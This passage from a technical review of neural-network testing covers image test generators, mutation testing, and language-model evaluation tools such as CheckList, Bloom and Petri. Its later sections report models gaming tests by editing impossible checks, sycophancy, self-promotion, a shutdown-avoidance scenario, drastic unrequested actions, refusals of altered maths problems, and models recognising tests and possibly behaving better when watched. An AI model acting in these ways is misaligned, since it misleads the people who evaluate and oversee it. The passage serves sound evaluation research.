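| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 | 0.51 | 0.974 |
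| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 | 4.93 | 87 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.27% | 0.22 | 12.26 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 | 0.3 | 743.35 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 60 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | Infinite | 0 | 540 |

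On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure from 72.04% of the seeds, but only 5.97% of its tests failed. SINVAD found failures from fewer seeds (52.3%), but 80.2% of its tests failed. DeepHunter's share of failing tests is low partly because it keeps altering images that pass. The share of seeds is the relevant measure for a tester who wants to know how many ordinary images have a failure nearby. The share of failing tests also matters when model runs are limited.

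SINVAD's share of failing tests exceeds its share of failing seeds, which is possible only if it made more tests from some seeds than from others. For example, if it made one image from each of 65 seeds out of 100 and none from the rest, and the classifier failed on 52 of those images, the shares would be 52% of seeds and 80% of tests. Unequal numbers of tests per seed are enough to explain the gap, so it need not mean, as Mzoughi and colleagues suggest, that SINVAD focuses more on adversarial examples than on finding defects.

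DeepFault made the classifier fail on 1% of the digits and 90% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute the poor result on digits to a mismatch between DeepFault's strategy and such simple images. But on average, DeepFault changed the photographs about 60 times as much as the digits, and the difference in image size accounts for a factor of two at most. If both averages use the same pixel scale, DeepFault may have done badly on digits because its default settings hardly altered them.

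### What a 100% failure rate can hide

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is the least useful result in the table, because its variational autoencoder couldn't handle the large photographs and produced some completely black images. The infinite average change is another sign of failure, since pixel values have a maximum and two ordinary images can't be infinitely far apart.

A program that returned a black picture for every seed would score almost as well. The classifier would give every black picture the same label, which would match the seed's label for only about one seed in 1,000, so the tester would record a failure rate of about 99.9%. Those failures would reveal nothing about how the classifier handles photographs. Mzoughi and colleagues recognise that SINVAD's ImageNet images are invalid, but they didn't have people check the other tools' failures. Human ratings in earlier studies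 show how many of those failures could be false.

LPIPS is used to measure how natural the images look, but it only measures how far each image is from its seed. A tool that returned every seed unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. DeepFault's digits have the second-best score, 0.17, probably because the tool barely changed them.

Mzoughi and colleagues also report that tools that produce more failures tend to produce less natural images. Some of this is expected when naturalness is measured by distance from the seed, because larger changes usually cause more failures. The pattern doesn't hold on MNIST, where AdvGAN has both the highest failure rate and the best LPIPS score.

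For diversity, they use the standard deviation of the size of the changes, shown in the table as the spread. This ignores what kind of change a tool makes. A tool that only brightens images, by amounts of 1, 5 and 9, has a standard deviation of about 3.3. A tool that brightens one image, blurs the next and shifts a third, with each change of size 5, has a standard deviation of 0, although its tests are more varied.

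The spread also tends to be larger for tools that make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, SINVAD has the highest spread, but that spread is only 17% of its average change, compared with 40% for DeepHunter. DeepHunter would therefore rank first if the measure accounted for the size of the changes.

The running times have a similar problem. Mzoughi and colleagues timed each tool on only ten seeds and say that SINVAD's times on the two smaller datasets come mainly from training its autoencoder. That training happens only once, so it would add far less to the time per image over 1,000 seeds.

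### Grouping failures by likely cause

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried to count faults more directly in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. Their method groups similar failures and treats each group as one fault:

1. Run the model on its training and test images and collect every image that it misclassifies.
2. Put each of these images through VGG-16, an older image classifier, and record 512 numbers that describe shapes, colours and other features.
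3. Add two more numbers, one for the correct class and one for the class that the model chose.
4. Compress the 514 numbers to a smaller set with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
5. Find dense groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that leaves isolated images out of any group.

In these results, the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of clusters. A LeNet-5 digit classifier misclassified 9,270 images, which formed 85 clusters, while a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10 misclassified only 2,880, which formed 187. These cluster counts are estimates, since they depend on settings such as the minimum cluster size.

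Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether clusters correspond to faults by retraining two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of a network's ten largest clusters, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
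| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The original networks had misclassified all of these images, so their accuracy on them was 0%. The improvement on other clusters could come from overlapping faults, or just from a retrained network making somewhat different mistakes. The difference of about 39 percentage points between the two columns is better evidence that images in a cluster share a weakness.

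It doesn't show what the weakness is. The clustering uses the correct class and the predicted class, so a cluster may consist largely of deer that the network classified as horses. Retraining on more of those deer could make the network predict "deer" more often without correcting whatever caused the errors. The clusters also included misclassified training images, so some of the images in the 15% may already have been in the training data, which could raise the accuracy in both columns.

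With clusters in place of failures, Aghababaeyan and colleagues could ask which properties of a test set go with finding more faults. One candidate was geometric diversity,

$$G(S) = \det(VV^{\top})$$

where each row of $V$ holds the VGG-16 features of one image. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, this equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$. It is 0.03 at an angle of 10 degrees, when the images are very similar, and 1 at 90 degrees.

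In one study, which used random test sets of 100 to 1,000 ordinary images, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of clusters of failing inputs was between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the networks. Most of the correlations for neuron coverage criteria weren't statistically significant, which adds to the doubts about coverage as a guide to faults. The correlation for diversity is modest, and it may be partly an artifact of the method, because the clusters and the diversity score both use VGG-16 features.

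Later work on choosing tests, including *DeepGD* (2023) and *CAFD* (2026), estimates faults in the same way. *CAFD* calls comparisons based on failure rates "highly misleading". Clusters of generated images may need extra care, however. If a generator leaves the same blur in hundreds of images, they may cluster because of the blur rather than anything the classifier gets wrong.

### Testing the tests with damaged models

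In mutation testing, the tester makes damaged copies of the model, called mutants, and checks how many the test set distinguishes from the original. This avoids having to guess how many faults the model has. A test set that misses most of the mutants would probably miss similar real faults.

*DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that generates new tests for the mutants a test set misses. The mutants come from DeepCrime, a tool that imitates mistakes developers have made. DeepCrime might delete part of the training data, mislabel some images or change the learning rate, and then train the network as usual.

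Two networks can differ slightly just because training is partly random. DeepCrime therefore trains 20 copies with the mutation and 20 without it. In these experiments, a test set detected a mutant if the two groups' results differed significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation.

Some damage is too slight for any test set to detect, so DeepCrime uses the training data as a reference. For each type of damage, the mutation score is

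$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{|K_{\text{test}} \cap K_{\text{train}}|}{|K_{\text{train}}|}$$

where $K_{\text{test}}$ and $K_{\text{train}}$ are the levels of damage that the test set and the training data detect. Suppose the damage consists of deleting training images, up to a limit of 99%. If the training data reveal deletions of 10% or more and the test set reveals only those of 25% or more, the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 10), or 0.83.

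DeepMetis alters digits by moving control points, as DeepJanus does. Its search tries to lower

$$f_1(x) = \sum_{m} \mathrm{eval}_m(x)$$

over several copies of the mutant, five in the main experiments. For a copy that still recognises the digit, $\mathrm{eval}$ is the same confidence margin that DeepJanus uses, and for a copy that fails, it is −1. If three copies have margins of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other two fail, the score is −1.3. A second score rewards images that differ from those already saved.

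DeepMetis saves an image only if at least one undamaged copy of the model classifies it correctly and at least one damaged copy doesn't. Its images therefore aren't failures of the model under test, and a developer will learn little from them about where the current model goes wrong. They are more useful for checking whether a later version has a new fault.

Riccio and colleagues tested DeepMetis on a digit classifier and on a network that estimates gaze direction from computer-generated pictures of eyes. The table shows the average mutation score before and after each tool added its images, for 12 mutants of the digit classifier and 10 of the gaze network. DLFuzz doesn't work on tasks with a numerical answer, such as estimating gaze direction.

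| Test set | Digits: score | Digits: images added | Eyes: score | Eyes: images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened set | 2% | – | 29% | – |
| With DeepMetis | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
| With DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | – | – |
| With DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |

The starting mutation scores were low because Riccio and colleagues had removed every digit that the classifier labelled with less than complete confidence. The full MNIST test set already scored 100%. DeepMetis then recovered most of the lost score, but putting some of the removed digits back might have worked as well, and those already had human labels. The experiment shows that DeepMetis can strengthen a weak test set, which could help a team that has only easy examples.

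DLFuzz performed almost as well as DeepMetis on digits, and only two of the 12 differences between them were statistically significant. DeepMetis's main advantage there was that it needed about a fifth as many new images, so people have fewer to label.

Riccio and colleagues also checked whether the new tests could detect damage that the search hadn't targeted. They left out one mutant at a time, along with any others that had the same type of damage, and generated tests for the rest. The enlarged test sets detected the left-out mutant in 82% of runs overall, 90% for digits and 71% for eyes. The lowest detection rate for digits was one run out of ten, for a mutant that behaved almost like the original.

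These scores matter only if mutants resemble real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested this on reproducible bugs from four public collections, measuring how often the inputs that detect a mutant also detect the corresponding real bug. Mutants created before training, as in DeepCrime, resembled real bugs more closely than mutants made by altering a trained network's weights. However, the paper cites studies in which altering a trained network was about 61 and 150 times faster than mutating before training, because it avoids retraining. The paper also notes that real faults often combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime introduces one at a time.

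*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) raises two further practical problems. The mutation score depends on which kinds of damage the tester chooses, and researchers calculate it with different formulas. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the mutants and the formula are the same.

Planting a fault that people can see tests a generator more directly. Dunn and colleagues used biased training data to plant eight faults, then measured how often the generated tests changed the visible feature behind each fault. For example, if a classifier linked cloudy skies with palaces, they would count how many of the images it misclassified as palaces had become noticeably cloudier.

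### Retraining as evidence of a fault

In ordinary software, a programmer can confirm a fault by changing the code and checking that the failures disappear. For a neural network, testers often retrain the model on some of the failing images, such as 9s drawn with thin strokes. If the retrained model then recognises other thin-stroked 9s, the failures probably came from a gap in its training. The strength of this evidence depends on which images the testers use to measure the improvement.

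Tests used for retraining can't measure the improvement, because a large network can memorise 1,000 images and their labels without getting better at anything else. Selection adds to the problem. The tester picked images that the old model got wrong, so the old model's accuracy on them was 0%, and even a retrained network that is no better overall will probably get some of them right.

Holding back some of the generated images from retraining keeps a model from scoring well on the test through simple memorisation. *CAGFuzz* (2019), for example, included in its test data the 35% of generated examples that it hadn't used for retraining. But two images made from the same seed can be almost identical, and a random split may put one in the retraining set and the other in the test set. The retraining result in *DeepTest* (2017) has the same problem, because neighbouring video frames could end up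 in both sets. *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding* (2021) uses a safer method, generating retraining examples only from training-set seeds and test examples only from test-set seeds.

Even with separate seeds, the network may only have learned to handle one generator's style. After retraining ResNet18 on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and altered versions, Baresi and colleagues reported an accuracy increase of 52.27% on altered images and 20.19% on the original test images. For simulated street scenes, the average IoU rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on altered images and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals.

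The gains on the original images are encouraging, but much smaller than the gains on images like those used for retraining. ResNet18 also trained for another 90 epochs (passes through the data), which could explain some of its improvement. A second copy trained for the same time on only the original photographs would show how much the altered images contributed.

Other studies measure resistance to adversarial attacks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) trained every network on 500 ordinary images and 500 generated ones, including those given standard adversarial training, which makes its comparison of training data fairer. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that images drawn from generative models, without any search for failures, raised accuracy under attack by 8.96 percentage points. Neither result is strong evidence of better accuracy on ordinary photographs,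 since Taori and colleagues found that resistance to attacks hardly predicted accuracy on newly collected ones.

Evidence on naturally collected images is scarce. Ghamizi and colleagues analysed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues, dating from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 21 didn't try to improve any property of the model, and the other nine measured accuracy on familiar kinds of data or robustness to small changes. None measured whether generated tests helped the model on data from a somewhat different source.

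The comparison by Attaoui and colleagues comes closest to a controlled study of different kinds of retraining data, because it scored every retrained network on real images. On the Mars task, retraining on DeepJanus's boundary inputs worked no better than retraining on images from randomly chosen simulator settings. An image score from the DeepJanus network had an even chance of being higher than one from the random-settings network. For a network retrained on DESIGNATE's images, that chance was 61%. On the street task, weather-altered photographs did worse than DESIGNATE's images, but this isn't a fair test of augmentation because the GAN had removed cars from some of the photographs.

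Searching for failures can therefore produce better training data than random sampling, but it doesn't always, and a high failure rate doesn't reliably predict when it will. To measure how much the search contributes, researchers would need to retrain copies of the same network on equal numbers of images found by search, images sampled at random and images with simple alterations. They would also need to train another copy on the original data for just as long, then test all the copies on images from a new source. Hu and colleagues describe one suitable dataset, iWildCam, whose test photographs come from different wildlife cameras than its training photographs.

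## Generating tests for language models

Testers can alter a language model's inputs, write new ones or search for failures, as they do with images. But text is harder to alter without changing its meaning, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence, whereas a picture can still show the same thing after faint changes to thousands of pixels. The output may also be an essay, a computer program or a long series of actions, with no single correct label.

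### Templates and word substitutions

In 2020, most language tests still had labels. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a method and tool for testing models that did tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive or negative. The tester writes a template with gaps, such as "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)", and lists words for each gap. Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences such as "I didn't love the food", all of them negative. CheckList has three types of test:

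| Test type | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" | Negative |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same sentiment |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to the tweet | Sentiment no more positive |

Minimum functionality tests are synthetic data with known labels. The other two types are metamorphic relations.

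Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa, a research model with 94.8% accuracy on an ordinary test set, failed on only 7% of these sentences, but on 30% of those with a neutral phrase between the negation and the praise. These rates are for sentences built from templates, which few real reviews follow so closely.

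Other tools replace words in existing sentences and keep the old label. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) checked how often that label was still right. They generated 8,000 tests with four tools, including CheckList, and the models appeared to fail on 3,262. People then judged 500 of these reported failures, with three people for each. In 44%, the correct label had changed, so the failure was a false alarm. One tool had turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork" and still expected a negative answer. Only 15% of the 500 both kept their meaning and read naturally.

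AEON, their tool, filters such tests with two scores. The first measures similarity of meaning. A comparison of whole sentences can miss a change to one important word, so AEON also compares the few words around each change:

$$S = 0.1\,m + 0.2\,a + 0.7\,w$$

Here $w$ is the similarity of the whole texts, $m$ is the lowest similarity around any change, and $a$ is the average around all the changes. If two changes score 0.4 and 0.8 and the whole texts score 0.95, $S$ is about 0.83.

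The second score measures naturalness. AEON hides each word in turn and uses a language model to estimate how likely that word is in that position. "Charged" and "indicted" can mean the same thing in a courtroom, but "indicted" is very unlikely in a question about an iPhone battery. Filtering with both scores reduced the share of reports that were false alarms from 44% to 26%.

Newer filters can do better. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) found that people agreed with an automatic check on 94.7% of the altered texts it accepted. However, the automatic checks overrated texts altered by simple rules, and rewriting by a language model gave more natural results. The 94.7% also covers accepted texts in general, and as with images, agreement could be lower for those that make a model fail.

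### Metamorphic relations for text

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Under some of them, the answer should change in a particular way. For example, turning a full stop into an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment, and swapping the two people in "Ann is Ben's mother" should reverse the relationship. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Drowzee, a tool that derives new questions by applying logical rules, such as negation and symmetry, to facts from a knowledge base.

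Cho and colleagues ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models, for a total of 561,267 tests. On average, 18% of the tests broke their relation, with a range from 0% to 80% across relations. The source texts came from labelled datasets, so the researchers could also check how often the original answer was wrong:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
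|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The relations therefore missed about 73% of the wrong original answers (27 out of 37), probably because the models often made the same mistake twice. But the 11% of tests in the lower left are possible errors that the original labels couldn't reveal.

Many of the broken relations were false alarms, most often because the alteration was faulty. Misspelling "What is the capital of Chile?" as "What is the apitpul of Chile?", for example, produces a different, unclear question. Comparing free-form answers caused other false alarms. The program treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity score was above 0.8, and it sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer answer that meant the same. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles II was related to Charles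 I, though both are true.

Rerunning a failing test doesn't reveal whether the failure is a false alarm. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing tests nine times each. Of the genuine failures, 21% recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. A model's real mistakes often vary between runs, whereas a badly altered question has the same flaw each time.

Problems with one exact answer avoid most of the difficulty of comparing answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which objects are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points, but fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

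Accuracy alone can also hide unstable answers. When the researchers added irrelevant statements, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, which a tester could measure by asking the original question twice.

Other recent results depend heavily on the model and the alteration. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a red herring that left the correct answer unchanged lowered accuracy on a graduate economics exam by about 12 points. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text alterations to competition mathematics problems. Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy, while open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude refused many of the altered problems. A refusal lowers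 the score but isn't a reasoning error, so testers should count refusals separately.

Altering tests can also show whether a failure depends on particular wording. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, paraphrased 50 of its tests. GPT-5.2's failure rate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, stayed at 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of bringing memories into unrelated topics rose from 68% to 76%. These similar rates suggest that the failures depend more on meaning than on phrasing, although the rates don't show whether the same tests failed both times.

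### Tests written by a model

Testers can't list every acceptable reply for a behaviour such as sycophancy, so they describe the behaviour, have a model write scenarios that might bring it out, discard the poor ones and have another model score the results. They can make new tests quickly this way, which matters because fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes that old tests can end up in the training data of new models or become too easy for them.

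Its tool Bloom, described by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, has four stages:

1. **Understanding:** A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and writes a detailed account of what to measure.
2. **Ideation:** It writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. **Rollout:** A model acts out each scenario. It plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the model under test tries to use, such as a file search.
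4. **Judgment:** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. A model whose conversations all score 6 has a rate of 0%, so a tester should look at the average score too.

The judge can also score how unrealistic or invalid each scenario is, so the tester can remove the worst ones. In one experiment on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself when judging, this filter slightly raised the elicitation rate. As with synthetic pictures, a filter can change the rate the test is supposed to measure.

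To check whether Bloom detects a behaviour known to be present, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering the user or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. But the hidden instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, so the tests matched the behaviour unusually closely. Bloom may be less able to detect a tendency that arises by accident in training.

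### How reliable are the judge and the tester?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. With 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. Agreement was better for very low and very high scores than for borderline behaviour.

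The Claude judges' scores hardly changed across five readings of the same conversation, while GPT-5's varied much more. This makes the Claude judges more consistent, but their scores could still be wrong.

The choice of model for the other stages also matters. One altered model, which became increasingly cheerful during a conversation, scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary version when other models ran the scenarios, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 ran them. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the tester was poor at bringing out the behaviour. The model that writes the scenarios can also bias them. Grok 4 wrote more questions on political topics that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model did.

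Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where correctness is objective, such as whether a difficult proof is valid or a program works, because the judge may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct. Running a program is a better oracle than the judge.

Testers can also use metamorphic relations on the judge. For example, a toxicity score shouldn't fall when someone adds an insult. *SANE* (2026), which generates such tests automatically, counts a test as valid only if three conditions hold:

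$$J = A \times Z \times I$$

A test is valid only if the relation it checks fits what the judge is meant to measure, the altered text contains the intended change, and the expected result applies to that particular text. If each condition holds for 90% of tests, independently of the others, only about 73% of the tests are valid.

### Searching for a behaviour

Bloom writes its scenarios before receiving any replies, although the simulated user does adapt during the conversation. Petri, a separate Anthropic tool, searches more actively. An auditor model plays the user and the tools, and uses each reply to choose what to try next. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

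A search can also rewrite a whole scenario between attempts, using the judge's score as the fitness function. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. In the first version, the user politely disagrees, the model keeps its answer, and the judge gives the conversation a 2. In the second, the user claims to be a professor, and the score rises to 5. In the third, the user is angry and about to lose a job, the model gives in, and the score rises to 9.

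This search can change a scenario so much that the behaviour it was meant to expose is no longer wrong, just as a search can turn an image of a 9 into a 4. For example, if the rewritten user messages include good evidence that the model's answer was wrong, the model should change its answer, but a judge that overlooks the evidence may still report a failure. Someone has to check that the behaviour is still wrong in the final scenario.

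Security testers use similar searches to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios.

### When the model recognises a test

Realism has an additional purpose in tests for language models. An unrealistic scenario may reveal that it is a test, and the model may then behave better than it otherwise would. This problem does not arise with a digit classifier, which treats a picture the same way whether or not it is part of a test.

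OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In the Bloom experiments, four of the 16 models repeatedly showed signs of recognising the tests: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.

Testers often count how many times a model says it is being tested, but this misses any model that recognises the test without saying so. They can also show a model a finished transcript and ask how realistic it looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, so they used a comparison instead. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript and tries to pick out the test. The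 realism win rate is the share of pairs where it picks wrongly. If the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, the rate would be about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues applied this measure to Petri tests in which a coding assistant has to fix a bug, but one of the checks on its work is impossible to pass. The tests measure whether the assistant cheats, for instance by editing the check. Petri normally generates the surrounding program and instructions. When they let it use real programs, instructions and tool descriptions, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still picked out the test about two thirds of the time.

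Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the model learns that it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the new version raised it to 19.3%.

Petri 2.0 uses another model to check each of the auditor's messages and request a rewrite if one looks unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding background details and removing statements that nobody was watching. On Claude models, the manual revisions reduced recognition of the tests by a median of 21.7%, the automatic check by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 40% to about 21%. The figures cover only recognition that the models put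 into words.

### What recognition means for use

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often, but the estimate was very uncertain. This is weak evidence that recognition makes no difference, because the more realistic tests were still fairly easy to identify. A model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that the situation is real.

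A model may also fail a more realistic test less often because the test has become less effective. Most models in the Petri 2.0 experiments misbehaved about as often with the realism measures as without them, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios hid it among ordinary details.

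Models can also mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real users had sent to chatbots, the models' output mentioned a possible test about 1% of the time. If a model is more careful with requests it treats as possible tests, it will sometimes be more careful with real users too.

The main problem with a model recognising tests is that its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose a model passes 100 tests of the same kind. If it behaved as it would in use, its true failure rate on such tasks is probably below 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. But if it recognised 90 of the tests and may have behaved better because of that, only the other ten are informative, and passing ten tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even this limit holds only if the tester knows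 which ten tests the model didn't recognise.
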